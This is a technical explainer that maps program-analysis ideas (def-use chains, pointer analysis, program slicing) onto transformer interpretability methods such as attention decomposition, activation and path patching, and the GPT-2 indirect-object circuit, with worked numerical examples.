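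If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the stream is $(3, 3, 0)$ and the reader gets 12. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −2, the stream is $(-3, 0, 6)$ and the reader gets 0, as if neither component had written anything. B's score was below the baseline, but on this input B completely cancels A's effect on the reader. The composition score measures how well a writer and a reader line up, but not how much the writer will write on a given prompt.

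Real heads write and read along many directions at once, which makes the score harder to interpret. The forum post *formalizing composition* shows that the score depends on how well each direction of the writer lines up with each direction of the reader, weighted by their strengths. In GPT-2 small, each head uses 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. If one of a writer's 64 equally strong directions matched one of a reader's exactly, and all the others were perpendicular, the score would be 1/64, or about 0.016. Random matrices of this size score about 0.036, so two heads connected by one exact match would score lower than chance.

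Composition scores did help explain a small model. In a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues found K-composition between a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and several second-layer induction heads. The first-layer head copies each token's identity into the residual stream at the next position. An induction head uses this information to find the position just after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies the token there. If "Potters" appeared earlier as the tokens "Pot" and "ters", the induction head predicts "ters" when "Pot" appears again.

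This resembles a def-use chain, with the first head as the definition and the induction head's key as the use. The original diagram showed no other significant composition because of a bug in how the software calculated the norm. The later, corrected scores show that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Nothing is killed by default

We can apply the reaching-definitions equations to the residual stream by treating each component's output as a definition. Addition doesn't overwrite anything, so every kill set is empty and every write reaches every later read. For GPT-2 small, this gives the same 11,611 edges as in the previous section. P has only seven chains because each use matches only definitions of the same register. A transformer's components all read from and write to the same stream, so matching reads to writes by location removes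 no edges.

Writes to the stream can also interfere with each other, whereas setting r3 doesn't change r2. In the example above, a reader using $(1, 2, 2)$ would receive $9a$ and nothing from B, because A's and B's directions are perpendicular. But three dimensions allow only three mutually perpendicular directions, so a fourth writer would overlap with at least one of the others. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports that most earlier attention heads write at least something into the query or key subspace of each later head. A nonzero virtual weight is therefore weak evidence that two heads work together.

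In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found a three-dimensional subspace that GPT-2 uses to mark the positions of items in a list. When many items crowd this subspace, the model copies the right one less reliably.

A machine instruction encodes which registers it reads and writes, but nothing in a transformer labels the locations in the residual stream. The analyst has to work out which directions serve as locations, and different heads may divide the same space differently.

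### Components that erase

A component can remove an earlier write by adding its negative. In the example, a neuron could multiply the stream by $(1, 2, 2)/9$, which recovers $a$, and then add $-a \cdot (1, 2, 2)$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, this changes the stream from $(3, 3, 0)$ to $(2, 1, -2)$, which is B's write alone, and the reader gets 4 instead of 12. Any component that reads the stream before the neuron acts still receives A's write.

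Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in trained models. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost directly opposite to their input weights, as in the example. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and have a $W_{OV}$ matrix with large negative eigenvalues, so along certain directions they write back a negative multiple of what they read. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these components may free up space in the stream, because demand for it is so high.

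This evidence comes from the shape of the weights, and Elhage and colleagues offer it tentatively. They also note that such components might delete information only in some cases. For example, a neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative would erase A's write when $a$ is positive and leave it unchanged otherwise. An analyst can add a definition to a component's kill set only if the component erases it completely on every input, so A's write wouldn't belong in this neuron's kill set. To demonstrate even a partial erasure, an analyst would have to show that a particular write is present before the component acts and smaller afterwards.

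### Tracing what makes a head attend

Since almost every write reaches almost every read, a useful analysis has to find which writes matter to a given read. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) does this for one type of read, the query and key inputs that determine which position an attention head attends to. A conference presentation of the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes a search for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to that position if those components had not written to that subspace. Franco and Crovella call this attention-causal communication (ACC).

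Their method begins with the singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$, which splits the matrix into a sum of simple pieces. The score between a destination token, with stream $x_d$, and a source token, with stream $x_s$, becomes

$$x_d^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Each piece pairs a direction $u_k$ that the head reads at the destination with a direction $v_k$ that it reads at the source, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. These directions come from the head's weights, so they provide candidate locations for that head only.

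Softmax makes it hard to divide an attention weight among the components that write to the residual stream, because each weight depends on the scores at all positions. ACC therefore replaces the weight with the score at the chosen source minus the average score at the other positions. It keeps the fewest directions that account for this difference, then the fewest components that write to those directions.

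*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a refined version, ACC++, which tests every combination of component and direction separately and works with the real attention weight. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, 144 earlier components and 64 directions give 9,216 candidates. ACC++ uses gradients to estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight, then removes candidates in order, starting with the highest estimate, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals. The threshold is typically 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight the source would get if the head spread its attention evenly.

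To build a circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the model's answer. It finds the signals behind each head's attention, moves to the components that wrote them, and repeats. This requires one forward pass and no second prompt for comparison.

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on three small models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. One task was indirect object identification, or IOI, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". The average circuit sizes for IOI were:

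| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The other tasks were choosing a gendered pronoun and completing a range of years with a later year. The paper says ACC++ circuits are two to ten times smaller than ACC circuits, but its figures vary more widely. Pythia's IOI circuits lost only 38% of their nodes, while Gemma's pronoun circuits shrank from 806 edges to 7.

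A smaller circuit is an improvement only if the signals it keeps matter. Most of these signals use a single direction, and removing some of them changed IOI performance much more than removing random signals did, even though the residual stream barely changed. A language model wrote a short description of each signal from examples of text where the signal was strong. A signal counted as interpretable if a statistical test found that its description fitted these examples better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. This is a low bar, as the test is only meant to distinguish signal from noise.

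The same head can also use different signals on different prompts, which a list of components would not show. GPT-2 small uses head 9 of layer 9 to copy the right name in IOI, whichever name comes first. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal whose automatic description is "second item in a parallel pair". This signal can't identify the right name when it comes first in the pair, so the head then relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

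### Are these signals def-use chains?

ACC++ signals have the basic form of a def-use chain, since each one links a write by a particular component to a read by a particular head. The full set of candidate signals adds up exactly to the head's attention scores, so it includes every write that affects them.

The final list is much more selective. A def-use chain exists whenever a value may reach a use, even if it changes nothing there, but ACC++ keeps a signal only if removing it helps push the attention weight below the threshold. If a component raises the scores at all positions equally, softmax cancels the effect, so ACC++ gives it no credit even though the head reads its output. A component that lowers the weight at the chosen position would normally be left out too, because the procedure first removes the candidates that raise the weight. The circuit also depends on the choice of threshold.

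ACC++ covers one prompt at a time, so its results are closer to the chains from a single execution of P than to the seven static chains. On (2, 7), an analyst would see the chain from line 4 to line 8, and on (5, 7) the chain from line 6 to line 8. Similarly, in the IOI results, the same head receives information from different sources on different prompts. But on each run of P, only one definition of r3 supplies line 8, while the head always reads the sum of all the writes.

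The largest gap is that ACC++ traces only what a head uses to choose which position to attend to. For the attention head from the first section that computes G, on (5, 7), ACC++ could trace the component that wrote the first input, which makes the head attend to the position holding 14, but not the component that wrote the 14. In P, this is like following the chain from line 1 to the test at line 5 and leaving out the chains that carry the doubled value to the output. ACC++ also stops at MLP layers. It can report that an MLP layer wrote a signal, but not which earlier writes caused that signal.

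*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) addresses both gaps with a method called UNPACK. UNPACK also works backward from the answer in a single forward pass, but it continues through MLP neurons and can follow a head's query, key and value inputs. On GPT-2 small, it recovered the three connections between groups of heads that earlier researchers had found in the IOI circuit, including which input each connection uses. It also assigned the correct name more credit than any other token on 97 of 100 prompts.

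At every read, UNPACK has to divide credit among many writers, and Chen and colleagues compare six versions of the rule for doing so. Contributions that cancel or nearly cancel are a particular problem. If A contributes 8 and B contributes −8, as in the example above, their total is zero, so their shares can't be calculated by dividing by it. If the total is close to zero, the shares become enormous. UNPACK limits their size by keeping the denominator from getting too small. An analyst tracing r3 through one run of P doesn't need a rule for dividing credit, because a single definition supplies the whole value.

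## Pointer analysis and attention as memory access

Def-use chains are easy to find for registers, because each instruction specifies the registers it reads and writes. But instructions that access memory often don't specify a fixed address. The store `memory[r2] = 9` writes to whatever address r2 holds, and r2 may depend on the input. Before linking this store to later loads, an analyst has to work out which addresses r2 can hold.

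Alias analysis, also called pointer analysis or points-to analysis, determines whether two memory accesses always touch the same location, never overlap, or may overlap on some runs. *Formally Verified Binary-level Pointer Analysis* (Verbeek, Shokri et al., 2025) estimates that about 28% of the instructions in a typical x86-64 program write to memory. If an analysis can't narrow down the destination of even one of these writes, it must assume the write could change anything, including the return address, which determines where execution continues after the current function. The analysis may then lose track of control flow as well.

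### Two stores and one stack slot

In the following program, sp holds the address of the function's local data on the stack, each slot there is four bytes long, and r1 can't be negative:

```
(1) r1 = input0
(2) if r1 > 1 go to (9)
(3) memory[sp] = 7
(4) memory[sp + 4] = 8
(5) r2 = sp + 4 * r1
(6) memory[r2] = 9
(7) r3 = memory[sp]
(8) output r3
(9) stop
```

On input 0, line 6 overwrites the 7 from line 3, and the program outputs 9. On input 1, line 6 writes to the next slot and the program outputs 7.

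An analyst can cover both cases with abstract interpretation, which executes a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of individual values. Each operation has a rule that produces a set large enough to include all the real results. Where two paths meet, the analysis merges their sets.

*Analyzing Memory Accesses in x86 Executables* (Balakrishnan and Reps, 2004) applied this idea to binaries and called the result value-set analysis. UC Riverside's lecture slides *Static Binary Analysis* still present it as the foundation for many modern tools, and angr uses it to resolve jump tables. The method divides memory into regions, with one for each function's stack data, one for each instruction that allocates heap memory, and one for global data. It represents an address as a region plus an offset. The analysis assumes that regions never overlap, so in its model a write to the heap can't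 change a stack slot.

Offsets that appear literally in the code, such as 0 and 4 in lines 3 and 4, mark where one variable ends and the next begins. For each register and variable, the analysis then tracks a strided interval, which is a range of numbers at a fixed spacing. After line 5, r2 holds a stack address with offset 4[0, 1], meaning 4 times a whole number from 0 to 1. The spacing matters because a plain range from 0 to 4 would include offset 1. A four-byte write there would change parts of both slots, so the analysis would have to assume that they could contain anything.

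| After line | r2 | Slot at sp | Slot at sp + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | unknown | {7} | {8} |
| 5 | stack, offset 0 or 4 | {7} | {8} |
| 6 | stack, offset 0 or 4 | {7, 9} | {8, 9} |

Line 6 causes a weak update, which adds the new value to each slot's set and keeps the old values, so lines 3 and 6 both have def-use chains to line 7. If the test at line 2 let only input 0 through, r2 would have a single possible offset, and the analysis could make a strong update, replacing {7} with {9} and killing the definition at line 3. If line 5 added 8 to the address, the two stores could never overlap, and only line 3 would have a chain to line 7.

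A strong update requires more than a single offset. Balakrishnan and Reps don't allow strong updates for heap data or in recursive functions, because one location in the analysis may then stand for several real ones. The sets also don't record which values occur together. After line 6, the two slots hold either 9 and 8 or 7 and 9, but the table also allows 7 and 8, or 9 and 9.

### Loops and large binaries

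Loops can also make pointer analysis less precise. Balakrishnan and Reps analyse a program that fills the two halves of a ten-element array in one loop, using one pointer for each half, and then returns the first element. The first pointer advances by four bytes per iteration, so its set of possible offsets grows each time the analysis goes round the loop. To ensure that it finishes, the analysis uses widening, which replaces a growing bound with infinity. The pointer then appears able to run past the array and overwrite the return address.

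Balakrishnan and Reps restore the bound with a separate analysis of linear relations between registers. This analysis shows that the pointer always equals the start of the array plus four times the loop counter. The counter is at most 4 inside the loop, so the pointer stays in the first half of the array. Value-set analysis can also show that the returned element depends on the store through the first pointer and not on the store through the second. Their tool for C source code couldn't make this distinction because it treated the whole array as one object.

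The analysis assumes that the binary follows ordinary compiler conventions, such as keeping each local variable at a fixed stack offset. It reports possible violations as errors but in practice continues as if they were false alarms, so the results are valid only if no violation actually occurred.

Verbeek and colleagues reduce this reliance on hidden assumptions. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their pointer analysis covers every real destination under explicit assumptions. The analysis describes each pointer as precisely as it can, ideally with an exact formula such as the stack pointer minus 8. If the formula gets too complicated, the analysis keeps only the pointer's base, such as a particular heap allocation. If it can't identify a base, it keeps a list of the inputs used to compute the address.

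They ran it on about 1.4 million instructions. For 99.6% of the functions they analysed, the results were precise enough to show that the function leaves its return address and other critical stack data intact. The proof covers the Isabelle version, but the experiments used a copy written in Haskell. Some of the separations are only what the paper calls "desirable". For example, the analysis can assume that different functions' stack data never overlap, although a stack overflow could make them overlap.

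### A read that covers every position

Attention also reads from a computed location. The query acts as the address, and the values are the data. However, a head finds a position by the content of that position's key, rather than by a number as a processor does with memory.

Suppose a head has the query (2, 1) and can attend to three positions. The dot products of the query with their keys give the scores below. (Real heads usually also divide the scores by a constant.) Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, which here is 54.60 + 7.39 + 1 = 62.99.

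| Position | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.867 | 10 | 8.67 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.117 | 20 | 2.35 |
| 3 | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.016 | 30 | 0.48 |

The head reads about 11.5, a number that no position holds, because it reads all three positions at once and combines their values. The attention weights are the exact proportions of that combination, although they look like probabilities attached to a may-point-to set. Such a set describes the analyst's uncertainty. Line 6 of the program above may write to offset 0 or 4, but on any run it writes to exactly one of them. Since softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, a sound may-point-to set for any head contains every position it is allowed to see, so the set doesn't narrow down where the head reads.

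A position with a small weight can also have a large effect. If the value at position 3 were 3,000, that position would contribute about 48, far more than the other two combined.

Each weight also depends on the keys at other positions. If the third key were (4, −2), its score would be 6, and the weight at position 1 would fall from 0.867 to 0.117 even though its key and the query hadn't changed. In a program, changing the contents of one memory location doesn't affect which location a given address refers to.

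Writes are simpler in a transformer than in a binary. Each component writes only at the position where it runs, so only reads have computed addresses.

### Models that behave as if they held pointers

A head can spread its attention over many positions, but some models use attention much as a program uses pointers. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

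They found a pattern they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside data the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the model needs the payload, the pointer forms a query that matches the key formed from the address, and attention brings the payload forward.

In these stories, the references are ordering IDs, which record whether a character, object or drink came first or second. The model uses the IDs of Carla and the cup to look up the ID of the matching drink, then uses that ID to look up the word "coffee". This is like following a pointer to another pointer in a program.

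The evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. The second story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so that the correct answer is "tea", which comes first. Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final token from the run on this story into the original run. If the copied vector contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained a pointer to the first drink, the model should output the original story's first drink, "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

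In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model therefore seems to follow the pointer between layers 52 and 56.

Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the pointer and address have to match. They added a sentence stating whether one character can see the other's actions, and patched in activations from a story where this was reversed. In layers 24 to 31, patching only that sentence's tokens had no effect, and neither did patching only the question and answer tokens. Patching both together changed the answer. We would expect this if each patch alone left a new address with an old pointer, or the reverse.

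Prakash and colleagues also report results for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, but each experiment used 80 cases, all of which the model had answered correctly. The stories had only two characters, so the experiments couldn't show whether ordering IDs still work in a long list.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups. Their inputs resemble "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" They distinguish three ways in which a model could find the answer:

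- The positional mechanism looks for the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to "tea", which the model must have found in an earlier step.

To separate the three kinds of pointer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in the final token's activations from "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" In the original list, a positional pointer to the second group gives "jam", a lexical pointer to Ann gives "ale", and a reflexive pointer gives "pie".

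With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated near the start and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups, as if the pointer were imprecise. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer came last in its group, as "tea" does. The reflexive mechanism contributed most when the answer came first, as "Tim" does for the question "Who loves tea?" Attention can't read later positions, so the position of "Tim" can't contain information about the "tea" that follows it, and a lexical lookup would find no match there.

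Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the supposed reflexive pointer is just the answer itself by patching in activations from a list whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the original input. Patching at the layer just before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier activation thus behaved like a pointer to something absent from the original input, much as a program can keep the address of memory it has already freed.

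They then fitted a formula for the logit of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$. The other two terms each affect only one group, with a weight that depends on that group's place in the list. The formula scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement with the model's output probabilities. A purely positional pointer scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

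The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became more blurred for early groups.

### Why a head looked where it did

The patching experiments test hypotheses about what a pointer contains. A more direct approach is to take a head's score apart, as ACC++ does with directions from the head's weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use learned features instead. They train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few feature directions, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. If the query position has features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$,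 and the key position has features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the score is

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \left(f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term in the double sum is a query-key attribution, the amount that one pair of features adds to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to carrying a feature from one position to another, so they know which heads' scores to examine.

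Earlier graphs of feature effects treated attention patterns as fixed. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", those graphs showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Query-key attributions also show that it attended to "Sally" because the relevant heads attended to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

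To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of the important heads, which made up roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They needed to change many heads, probably because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

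The formula explains a score, but not the weight that the head uses. In the three-position example, the attributions for position 1 would be identical before and after its weight fell from 0.867 to 0.117. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for the competing positions too, but they still have to search those attributions by hand for the ones that matter.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, don't need trained features, but they do need to choose a property in advance. They collect queries $q$, keys $k^+$ that match the query on this property, and keys $k^-$ that don't, keeping everything else the same. They then average the products of the query and key coordinates and subtract:

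$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{+\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{-\top}]$$

For a small example, let a query be $(z, w)$, where $z$ is the property and $w$ is something unrelated, each randomly 1 or −1. A matching key is $(z, u)$ and a non-matching key is $(-z, u)$, where $u$ is also random. The average product of the first coordinates is 1 for matching keys and −1 for non-matching ones. All the other averages are the same for both, so they cancel:

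$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the property's own direction remains. In a real head, singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ shows how many directions the property uses and what they are. In heads that Lee and colleagues trained on artificial data, the method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties apart.

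They applied it to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, using prompts in which the model had to recall which of nine boxes held an item. In Llama, the item's place in the list, which corresponds to the positional mechanism, usually took up two or three directions. Its identity, which corresponds to the lexical mechanism, usually took up nine or ten. Swapping both components between the correct box's key and another box's key moved most of the attention to the other box, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. The two properties did not fully explain the attention scores.

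### From one prompt to all prompts

Recording a model's attention weights is a form of dynamic analysis, so it shows exactly what the model read on one prompt, but not what it would read on another. An analyst who tested only lists of two or three groups could reasonably conclude that the model uses positional pointers, but would be wrong about the middle of a longer list. Contrastive covariances are computed from thousands of prompts, but the result is still an average over prompts of the chosen kind.

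Value-set analysis covers every input, and its basic idea also works for softmax. Suppose we could prove that the score at position 1 always lies between 3 and 5 and the other two scores between 0 and 2. The weight at position 1 would then always lie between 0.58 and 0.99, so the head would always read mostly from that position. Such narrow ranges are hard to prove because queries and keys depend on everything the earlier layers computed. If we could prove only that each score lies between 0 and 5, the weight could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.99.

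## Program slicing and circuit discovery

Def-use chains and pointer analysis give an analyst individual links between instructions. Program slicing joins these links to find every part of a program that can affect a chosen value at a chosen point. Mark Weiser introduced the technique in 1981. It is especially useful in debugging, where the chosen value is wrong and the slice contains the code that could have caused the error. Circuit discovery similarly aims to find the components and connections in a neural network that produce a chosen behaviour.

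### Following dependences backward

The chosen point and variable form the slicing criterion. Computing a slice requires both data dependences, which are the def-use chains, and control dependences. An instruction is control dependent on a branch if one outcome of the branch always leads to the instruction and the other can bypass it. In program P, line 6 is control dependent on line 5, but lines 7 and 8 are not, because they run whichever way the test goes.

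A program dependence graph has instructions as its nodes and both kinds of dependence as its edges. For P, these are the seven def-use chains from earlier and one control dependence:

```
data:     1->5   1->7   2->3   2->7   3->6   4->8   6->8
control:  5->6
```

The backward slice is every node with a path to the criterion. For r3 at line 8, the search first adds lines 4 and 6, then lines 3 and 5, then lines 2 and 1. Line 7 has no path to line 8, so the slice is the whole program except line 7.

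This is a static slice, so it covers all inputs, but it is only as reliable as the graph. If a pointer analysis wrongly concludes that a store and a load never overlap, the slice may omit the store that caused a bug.

In 1988, Bogdan Korel and Janusz Laski introduced dynamic slicing, which uses only the dependences that arise in one run. On inputs (5, 7), the chain from line 4 to line 8 doesn't arise, so the slice drops line 4 as well as line 7. On inputs (2, 7), only that chain reaches line 8, so the slice contains only lines 4 and 8. It leaves out the test at line 5, even though the output would have been 14 if the test had gone the other way.

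### Dynamic slicing of a neural network

*Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies dynamic slicing to image classifiers. The slicing criterion is a set of input images and output neurons, such as the neuron for "cat". A backward search from an output neuron would reach almost every neuron in the network, so the paper's tool, NNSlicer, keeps only neurons and connections whose contribution is large enough.

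NNSlicer first records each neuron's average activation over the training data. It then runs a chosen image and calculates how far each neuron departs from its average. Working backward from the output, it gives input $i$ of neuron $n$ a local contribution of

$$c_i = C_n \cdot \Delta y_n \cdot w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

where $C_n$ is the contribution already assigned to $n$, $w_i$ is the weight of the connection, and $\Delta y_n$ and $\Delta x_i$ are the departures from average of the neuron and its input.

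Suppose $C_n$ is 1 and the neuron only adds its weighted inputs. The first input has weight 2 and is 3 above its average, and the second has weight −1 and is 4 above its average. The neuron is then 6 − 4 = 2 above its own average, and the local contributions are 12 and −8. NNSlicer discards the smallest contributions, up to a limit on their combined effect on the neuron. It reduces the rest to their signs because sizes in different layers aren't comparable. Here the inputs score +1 and −1. A neuron's total is the sum of its scores from all the neurons it feeds. A neuron that scores +1 through one neuron and −1 through another has a total of 0 and drops out of the slice, although it affected both.

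Zhang and colleagues tested three uses:

- **Detecting adversarial images**, which someone has altered slightly to fool the classifier. A second classifier predicts the label from the slice, and a disagreement with the network raises an alarm. Across 17 kinds of attack, this caught every adversarial image with an average precision of 83%. Each adversarial image was tested alongside its unaltered original, so the precision implies a false alarm on about one normal image in five.
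- **Shrinking a network** to a few classes of interest. With 55% of its weights removed, the network still had about 80% accuracy on those classes without retraining.
- **Protecting a network from theft** by hiding half its weights. An attacker who retrained the missing half on 50,000 images got less than 10% accuracy on the protected classes. Other ways of choosing which weights to hide left the attacker with over 30%.

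The slices therefore identify weights that matter to particular classes. They don't explain what those weights compute.

### Deleting code and rerunning the program

An analyst can also slice a program without a dependence graph. In 2014, David Binkley and colleagues presented ORBS, a tool for observation-based slicing. ORBS deletes a few lines, reruns the program on test inputs, and checks whether the chosen variable still takes the same values. If the values change, it restores the lines. It keeps trying deletions until none succeeds.

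We can do this by hand for P on inputs (5, 7), trying one line at a time from the top and treating any read of an unset register as a failure. Deleting line 1 fails because line 5 reads r1, and deleting line 2 or 3 fails for similar reasons. Lines 4, 5 and 7 can all go, since the output is still 14. On a second pass nothing reads r1, so line 1 can go too:

```
(2) r2 = input1
(3) r4 = r2 * 2
(6) r3 = r4
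(8) output r3
```

This shortened program is smaller than the dynamic slice, which keeps line 5 because the result of its test made line 6 run. But on (2, 7) the shortened program outputs 14 instead of 0. If we require the right output on both pairs of inputs, we can remove only line 7, and the result matches the static slice.

Observation-based slicing is the closest relative of circuit discovery, which also removes parts, reruns the model and compares the results.

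### Patching activations and paths

To find a circuit, researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. They also decide how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads or single neurons. Then they test which of these parts the behaviour depends on.

When researchers delete a component, they have to replace its output with another value, because later components still take that output as input. They can use zero, but later components may rely on the usual output, so zero can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues used on their stories, usually replaces the output with the component's output on a contrasting prompt. For circuit discovery, this prompt is similar to the original but lacks the information required for the behaviour.

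Activation patching changes what every later component receives. Path patching changes only what travels along chosen routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, made it general by giving each route from input to output its own copy of the input. Consider a model with two layers, $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, each of which adds its result to a residual stream that starts at $x$. There are four routes, so the output is

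$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = (2x_3 + x_2)^2 + 2x_1 + x_0$$

When all four copies are 1, the output is 12. If the contrasting input is 2, we can patch the routes separately:

| Copies changed to 2 | Routes patched | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | everything $f_0$ writes | 30 | 18 |
| $x_3$ | input to $f_0$ to $f_1$ | 28 | 16 |
| $x_1$ | input to $f_0$ to output | 14 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | input directly to $f_1$ | 19 | 7 |
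| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | everything $f_1$ reads | 39 | 27 |

The first row is ordinary activation patching of $f_0$, and the next two rows show that most of its effect passes through $f_1$. The last row shows that effects don't always add up. The two routes into $f_1$ change the output by 16 and 7 separately but by 27 together, because squaring makes them interact.

Each extra layer doubles the number of routes. GPT-2 small has 24 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, so it has about 17 million routes before the attention layers are divided into heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore test a hypothesis about which routes matter by patching all the others at once and measuring how far the result departs from the original model. On their scale, a hypothesis scores 100% if it reproduces the model's loss (its prediction error) on every example, and 0% if it does no better than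 assuming no routes matter.

They used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. In the simplest version, an induction head's key reads from the previous-token head, while its query and value read their tokens directly. On ordinary text, this explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding routes on which first-layer heads pass along the current token raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing matches on several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One head also seemed to copy words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding routes for this behaviour brought the total to 73.5%.

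### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching and produced the best-known circuit. The study investigated how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification (IOI), for example when it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The contrasting prompts had the same structure but three unrelated names. The metric was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one, which averaged 3.56. The correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% on the same task, probably because it requires the correct name to have a higher logit than every other token.

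Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, as a slicer does, first patching each head's direct path to the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) strongly favoured the correct name. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lowered the logit of the name they attended to, perhaps to limit the model's loss when it is wrong.

Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These "S-inhibition" heads attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to that name. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect.

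The S-inhibition heads get this position through their values, from two kinds of head that act at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token just after it, where previous-token heads have copied information about the name.

To check for missing parts, Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Similarly, deleting line 6 of P on inputs (5, 7) lets the 0 from line 4, which line 6 would have overwritten, reach the output. But this changes P's answer from 14 to 0, while the backup heads largely preserve GPT-2's. Patching only the name movers would therefore greatly understate their importance.

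The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the other heads' outputs with their averages on contrasting prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They left the MLP layers running, so the circuit doesn't show what those layers contribute. It also seems to omit some heads that the model can use. A complete circuit should respond like the full model when both lose the same heads, but Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two.

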